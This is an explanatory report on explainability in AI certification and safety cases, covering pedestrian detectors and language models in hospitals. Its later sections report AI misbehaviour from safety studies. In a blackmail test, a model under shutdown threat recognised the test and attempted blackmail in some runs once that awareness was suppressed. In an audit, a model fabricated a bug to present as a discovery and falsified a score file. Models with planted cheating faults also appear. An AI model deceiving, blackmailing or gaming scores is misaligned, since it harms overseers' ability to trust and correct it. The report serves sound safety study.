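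Almost all the experts, whatever their camp, thought that explainability cannot truly be measured and never will be, or that measuring it would at least require studies with users. Yet they also repeatedly called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, because without them companies would lack the information and resources to make sure they comply with the AI Act. Two experts thought that how much explanation society should insist on is a political question rather than one for engineers, and that the bodies that write technical standards are poorly equipped to answer it. One of them added that committee members may not have time to keep up with research on explanations.

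A regulator could measure how often controllers correctly override the waterworks network, since nobody can score how explainable it is. Article 14 is about this kind of oversight, and an experiment that included some wrong recommendations, like the experiments with clinicians, would test it directly.

### Conforming evidence and correct evidence

Two of the experts, both with the highest rating for certification expertise, raised a different worry. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standards, but they assume that it accurately describes the product and have no process for checking this. That assumption is usually safe for a wiring diagram or a crash test record, but a manufacturer can submit a wrong explanation in good faith.

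Suppose a standard calls for an interpretability analysis, and a car maker submits 500 heatmaps, made with Guided Backprop, that neatly outline every pedestrian. The file conforms to the standard, and the certifier approves it. But Guided Backprop produces much the same outlines for a network with random weights, so the heatmaps would have looked nearly as good if the detector had learned nothing. A dishonest manufacturer could go further and rig its model to produce almost any explanation it liked.

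Fresz and colleagues ask who should be responsible for preventing this. With current methods, manufacturers can hardly guarantee that their explanations are correct, and certifiers would need to know a great deal about explanation tools to check them. Delseny and colleagues, writing for industry in 2021, described a similar difficulty. They argued that a precise and correct explanation would let an authority assess a network with a proper understanding of its design, but that nobody could guarantee such an explanation exists, and that there were no concrete methods for proving one correct.

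According to EASA's conference paper, an AI-based tool used in safety work may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such checks, the tool should go through qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, as strict as the risk requires. EASA doesn't apply this principle to explanation tools in particular, but it suits them well. A heatmap that only prompts an engineer to edit some photographs needs no qualification, because the edited photographs serve as a check on it. Qualification is needed when a company submits a heatmap as proof of safety, and the car maker's 500 heatmaps would probably fail.

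### Explanations in a safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) sets out a common format. The case begins with a claim, which an argument divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. An assessor can then identify which claim depends on each piece of evidence.

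*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia et al., 2022) uses explanation methods to produce evidence about a model and shows where that evidence fits in a safety argument. Its example is a system that advises clinicians on when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. There is no complete specification of the right moment for every patient, so the usual method of checking software against its specification doesn't work. The paper concludes that explanation methods have a valuable role but are not sufficient by themselves to assure safety.

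Most of the 15 experts also called explanations a helpful asset, so their views are closer to this one than they first appear. They differ mainly in what the explanation has to prove. A clinician can compare the factors behind a ventilator recommendation with medical knowledge, and an implausible factor is a reason to investigate. The sceptical experts were thinking about assurance that a system is safe, and a plausible factor is very little evidence of that.

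Some researchers want certifiers to require more. *Explainable AI* (2026) proposes certifying systems on both "trust by performance" and "trust by understanding". It argues that performance figures hold only within limited bounds and don't show how a system fails or who is liable, while explanations would make decisions traceable and could reveal bias before it does harm. The criticism of performance figures is fair, but the proposal assumes that explanations are correct often enough for a certifier to rely on them, which the two certification experts doubted.

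*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a more modest use of explanation, the "root-cause argument". The developer reports a failure, lists possible causes, tests them against each other with tools such as ablation and counterfactuals, and shows that a repair removes the hazard. DeGrave and colleagues used the same method, without the repair, to study side markers on X-rays.

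A safety case can also omit explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, and the models in that component do not explain their outputs. But SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, with a deliberately simple operating domain. Its developers can generate as many pedestrians as they like and know exactly what each scene contains, neither of which is possible on a real street. SMIRK is therefore little evidence of whether a safety case for real traffic could omit explanations.

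### One claim about a pedestrian detector

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, proposes sorting the evidence for such a case into four categories and combining them in a structured way. The following sketch uses a simpler division into tests, formal verification, uncertainty estimates and explanations. The numbers are invented. Its claim is:

*The car fails to respond to a pedestrian in its path in at most one encounter in 10,000.*

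"Respond" means that the car brakes for the pedestrian, or that a monitor recognises conditions outside the operating domain, such as snow, and slows the car in time. Suppose traffic records show that 0.5% of encounters happen in such conditions. Then:

failure rate ≤ 0.995 × m + 0.005 × u

Here m is the share of pedestrians that the detector misses inside the operating domain, and u is the share of encounters outside it in which the monitor gives no warning. The formula includes the cautious assumption that the detector fails in every encounter without a warning. If m is at most 1 in 20,000 and u is at most 1%, the total is just under 1 in 10,000, so the claim holds.

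Both figures come from tests. By the 3/n rule, 60,000 independent encounters without a miss show with 95% confidence that m is at most 1 in 20,000. Three hundred encounters in snow, fog and similar conditions, with a warning every time, show with the same confidence that u is at most 1%. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, which is the figure the case should state. Both bounds also depend on the test encounters being like the real ones.

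**Formal verification** proves mathematically that a network's decision cannot change within a stated range of inputs, which even a million random tests could not prove. For example, the small detector reports a pedestrian when 2.0h₁ − 1.0h₂ + 0.1 is positive. Suppose that, for one image, camera noise can move h₁ between 0.7 and 0.9 and h₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible total is 2.0 × 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is positive, so noise within those ranges cannot make the detector miss this pedestrian.

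The proof also makes the tests more informative, because one image now represents every slightly noisier version of itself. That restores a small part of the uniformity hypothesis, which engineers lose when they can't read the program. But the proof covers only this image and this kind of change, and nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that contain a child. Fresz and colleagues note that verification often takes too much computation for networks of realistic size. One reason is that simple bounds grow wider at every layer. If they allowed h₁ to fall to 0.2, the lowest total would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, even if no real noise could produce that combination.

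The monitor acts on **uncertainty estimates**. It might compare each image with the training data or detect a drop in the network's confidence, as EXP-05 and EXP-07 suggest. The estimates support the part of the claim about snow and fog only because the 300 encounters showed that they rise when they should. Without testing in fog, a network that is confidently wrong there would go unnoticed.

Explanations help developers show that they have found and fixed a particular cause of failure. Suppose heatmaps led a team to suspect that an early version of a car's pedestrian detector missed people whose legs were hidden. Poor light or distance from the car could also have caused the misses, so the team tested all three explanations. Covering the legs in 300 photographs cut detections from 99% to 60%, covering patches of the same size elsewhere cut them only to 97%, and changing the light and distance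 made little difference. The team then collected images of people behind low walls and retrained the network. The new version detected all 300 people with covered legs, so it misses at most about 1% of such cases.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The figures for m and u | Conditions that the tests don't represent |
| Formal verification | No change of decision within a defined range, such as camera noise | Changes that nobody can define mathematically |
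| Uncertainty estimates | A timely warning outside the operating domain | Inputs on which the network is confidently wrong |
| Explanations | The cause of a known failure, and its repair | How often the system fails, and faults nobody has noticed |

The assessor can accept the case without trusting the heatmaps. If the heatmaps were wrong about the legs, the photographs with covered legs would have shown it, and a certifier can have those photographs run through the network again. This partly answers the worry that evidence can meet the requirements without being correct.

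If the assessor removed the explanations from the file, the figure of 1 in 10,000 would not change. But the explanations gave the team more reason to include people behind low walls in its 60,000 encounters. Without those cases, the same figure would apply to easier conditions than the car will face on the road.

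## What changes when the network is a large language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It adds the predicted token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Researchers designed most explanation tools for networks with a single output, such as a score for "pedestrian". A model that summarises a 2,000-token patient record in 300 tokens produces 300 outputs, and scoring every token of the record for each output gives 600,000 numbers. Many organisations also use these models only through a paid interface, so they cannot use most of the tools that examine the inside of a network.

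### What a hospital can find out through a paid interface

Suppose a hospital pays to use a model that summarises records and suggests which patients should see a specialist. The hospital's staff can only send and receive text, so they can't calculate gradients, ablate neurons, train a sparse autoencoder or trace an answer to training documents.

Staff can still change the input and compare the answers. To find out whether a line about asthma affects the advice, they can delete the line and run the model again. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so staff need to run each version several times. If the model suggests a specialist in 18 of 20 runs with the line and 7 of 20 without it, the line almost certainly matters for this patient.

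LIME automates such comparisons, but running 5,000 altered copies at ten seconds each would take nearly 14 hours. The developers Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said their usual methods become infeasible for large language models. They also complained that existing software explains only a fixed set of classification tasks, not text generation, and that good explanations are harder to get in languages other than English.

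An easier option is to have the model quote the passage that supports each suggestion. A clinician can compare the quotation with the record in seconds. The passage may not be what led the model to its suggestion, but the clinician can see whether it supports that suggestion.

For much else, the hospital depends on its supplier:

| What the hospital wants to know | What it can do itself | What it needs from the supplier |
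|---|---|---|
| Did this line in the record change the advice? | Edit the line and rerun | A version of the model that stays the same |
| How often is the advice wrong for our patients? | Test on its own records | Known weaknesses, results on similar tasks |
| Has the model already seen our test cases? | Write new cases | Sources and end date of the training data |
| Why did the advice change last week? | Rerun a saved set of cases | Notice of changes to the model or its built-in instructions |
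| What happened before this incident? | Log every input, output and setting | Continued access to the version then in use |
| Which internal features affected this answer? | Nothing | Its own analysis, or access for an independent examiner |

European law backs some of these requests. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required suppliers of new *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. It must also give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

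The supplier doesn't have to hand over weights or explain individual outputs, and it may protect its trade secrets. It must also record how it tested the model and the results, but it has to provide that fuller documentation only to the authorities, on request. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

A hospital that builds its own tool on a model can ask for the Article 53 documentation directly, but one that buys a finished product depends on the product's maker to pass on the relevant information. Once the postponed requirements for high-risk products apply, Article 25 will require the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. That agreement seems the best place to insist on fixed versions and notice of changes.

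### Asking the model to explain itself

The easiest way to get an explanation from a large language model is to ask for one, but the model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text. Its training data contain many explanations written by people, so when it gives medical advice, it can also give the reasons a doctor would probably give, whether or not they match the computation that produced the advice.

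*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes an experiment that shows how far the two can diverge. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food prices. They then wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, choosing the option it had rejected, and let it continue.

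In 88% of cases the model argued for the option the researchers had inserted. In 11% it ended its reply, and in the one remaining case it wrote that it had no preferences. But when the researchers inserted a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, or attributed an obviously wrong preference to somebody else, the model argued for the insertion only 3% of the time.

The reasons in the 88% cannot explain the choice, because the researchers made it. The model's internal activity also differed from its text. When the researchers translated the model's activations into words, "BUT" was unusually prominent just after the inserted choice. A clinician who asks why a model recommended a drug may likewise get fluent reasons for whichever drug happened to come first in the answer.

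Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told the model to pick a sport silently, then replaced its internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". The model named rugby, so in that case its report depended on the pattern. But when they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Its answer about the language and its writing relied on different parts of the computation.

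Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite a similar mismatch in arithmetic in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In earlier research by the same group, a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it reached the result.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, often called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. These steps are better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model computes the answer partly from them. But the model can also take steps that it never writes down. For example, one model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, without mentioning a spider. When researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

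A deployer can check for omissions in the written reasoning without seeing any activations. The hospital could add a line such as "the referring doctor suspects pneumonia" to 100 records and compare the answers with and without it. If the line changes 30 diagnoses but the reasoning mentions it in only 12 of those cases, in the other 18 the reasoning left out something that affected the answer, and a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed it.

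The result of such a check applies only to the version tested. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring. A hospital that relies on written reasoning should therefore repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model.

### How laboratories look inside a model

The companies that develop these models can use everything the hospital can't. They publish some of their findings in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a model for release. The method behind the "BUT" reading, the *Jacobian lens*, is one of their newest tools. It asks which words a pattern of activations usually makes the model more likely to write, now or later:

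J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax( W × norm(J × h) )

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text, and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same or a later position. J is a table of averaged gradients. W converts the final activations into a score for every token, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the gradients over 1,000 prompts so that J captures what a pattern of activations generally leads to, rather than its effect in one text.

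Correcting by J matters because layers encode information differently. Suppose h is (2, 1), and the last layer uses the first number for "lunch" and the second for "fake". Reading h directly would rank "lunch" first. If the layers in between usually halve the first number and double the second, J × h is (1, 2), and "fake" ranks first.

In a well-known safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The test measures whether the model attempts blackmail. It never did in 30 runs of each of six versions of the prompt. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs the model wrote that the situation was a test.

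The researchers then removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words from the activations and ran the test again. This time the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. These patterns are never removed in normal use, so the 7% doesn't estimate how often the model would attempt blackmail in a real company. But the change shows that the earlier result of 0 of 180 depended partly on signs that the situation was artificial. A deployer who sees such a result in a supplier's test report should therefore ask how realistic the test was.

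### From a fabricated bug to a repair

Other cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to find a bug in the core of an operating system. It failed, inserted a bug of its own and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the text turned to this plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before the text contained any word that suggested deception.

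An auditor reading the transcript would have noticed the fabrication without the lens, which added little here beyond an earlier signal. The lens could add more when a model writes down less. The word "fake" is only weak evidence of intent, since it accurately describes an invented bug whatever led the model to invent it.

In a similar case from the same audit, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic's summary describes this case but mentions no resulting change to the model or its release. Although the transcript came from an audit, the auditors may not have had the lens readings when they made their decision.

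The researchers tested a repair on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted the model partway through 10,000 tasks and asked it something like "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote its answers while it had a list of ethical principles in its prompt. The researchers then trained it only on those answers, not on the tasks themselves.

They then tested the model without asking any such question. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had already fabricated a bug, and the model had to write a progress report. The report scored 0 if it admitted the fabrication and 1 if it presented the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive. In one, the model checked the safety of launches and had instructions to suppress anomalies.

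| Average score (lower is more honest) | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-plays with a hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column is the best evidence that the internal patterns mattered. Removing the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "honestly" and "truth", undid nearly all the improvement on the reports. The same removal changed nothing for the untrained model. The evidence from the role-plays is weaker, because removing 63 such patterns also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. A language model graded all the answers, and 27 transcripts of one kind of dishonesty are a narrow test.

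The researchers trained the model on text and did not reward it for particular lens readings, so the lens is more useful as a check. If they had trained the model to produce clean readings, it might have learned to do so and still fabricated bugs, much as an image network can learn to produce a clean heatmap while still using a copyright tag.

### How much can the lens miss?

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with planted faults. One had learned to cheat on programming tests. At the start of its replies to 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens ranked words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" high, but these words were almost absent for a version without the fault. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of the fault. The researchers also knew what they had planted when they chose which words to count, an advantage a laboratory with a new model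 doesn't have.

The paper doesn't claim that all harmful reasoning passes through patterns the lens can read. The lens names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and readings from later layers sometimes make no sense.

Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. In his part of the external commentary invited by Anthropic, he says he expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses during audits, but also to produce many false positives and miss some important things. Heatmaps, too, have proved most useful as clues to test.

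The method at least needs little data, since Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens were enough to calculate a workable lens. A hospital that ran a model with public weights on its own computers could therefore use one, which is a reason besides price to choose such a model.

### Testing the labels on internal features

Sparse autoencoders find internal features without anyone naming them in advance, and another language model usually labels them. One way to test a label is *steering*. If a feature labelled "baseball" represents baseball, strengthening it should make the model write about baseball.

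Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with simpler methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each steered answer, a language model gave 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the overall score 0. Forcing baseball into an answer that no longer makes sense therefore doesn't improve a method's score.

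The simplest alternative, *difference-in-means*, needs labelled examples. It subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations steers the model. The dot product of this vector and the activations for a new text gives a score for whether the concept is present.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (AUC) |
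|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting the words in the text | not tested | 0.914 |

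Inaccurate feature labels caused much of the poor detection. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the autoencoder often contained a suitable feature with a different label. Wu and colleagues blame the automatic labelling for part of the poor results. But better detection did not improve steering, and even the higher AUC was hardly better than that of counting words. Word counts may do unusually well here because a language model wrote the test texts and tends to repeat itself.

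Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that Wu and colleagues picked the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect what the model writes, and find that the output features steer much better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports further gains from combining similar features.

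Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply most directly, in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the websites, the features' scores were about the same as the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but lower than the score for prompting.

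This shows that some features do what their labels suggest, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Wu and colleagues tested a sample of 500 published labels, good and bad, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only labels that fitted well. Jørgensen and Hansen's topics were also simpler, which raised the scores for prompting too. Their method needs labelled data, so it loses part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders. They also found that selecting features by their effect on the output helped only modestly, which fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' explanation.

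A prompt's advantage at steering matters little to someone who wants to know what is inside a model, since a prompt doesn't reveal that. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and doubt its value in products, but they value it as a test of labels. The detection results matter more for safety. If a hospital's supplier wanted an alarm for a known problem, such as a confused drug dose, it would do better to collect labelled examples and use difference-in-means. A sparse autoencoder is more promising for problems that nobody has thought to label, but AxBench did not test that use.

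*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also describes a gap between how readable a sparse autoencoder's features are and how well they steer the model. This gap supports a complaint by Moshkovitz and colleagues that explanations such as sparse autoencoders and written reasoning rarely influence real work. They criticize methods that promise to help particular users, not research that mainly aims to understand how models work.

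### Language models in safety-critical work

Dhaini and colleagues' interviews show that ordinary developers were far from using the laboratories' methods in 2024. Besides SHAP and LIME, six of the 15 interviewees used gradient methods and one used decision trees, but nobody mentioned sparse autoencoders or circuits. Explainability was a main requirement in the projects of seven interviewees, optional for five and neither for three. The seven included people who worked on finance and on medical data. Some interviewees, such as an engineer looking at a model's decisions about medical texts, also struggled to interpret explanations outside their own subject.

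These methods are better suited to a model that accepts or rejects insurance claims than to one that writes advice. Readable advice can still be hard to check, as the results from the trained physicians in Pakistan suggest.

Developers can sometimes design a product so that its safety depends less on explaining the model. Suppose a manufacturer's AI assistant tells technicians how tightly to fasten the bolts on a pressure vessel. The model can find the relevant page of the manual, while an ordinary program copies the value from the manual's table and displays it beside the part number. The model can still pick the wrong page, but the technician can compare the part number with the one stamped on the vessel. The manufacturer can also test the model on 3,000 questions. If it finds the right page every time, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it picks the wrong page for at most about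 one in 1,000 questions like those tested.
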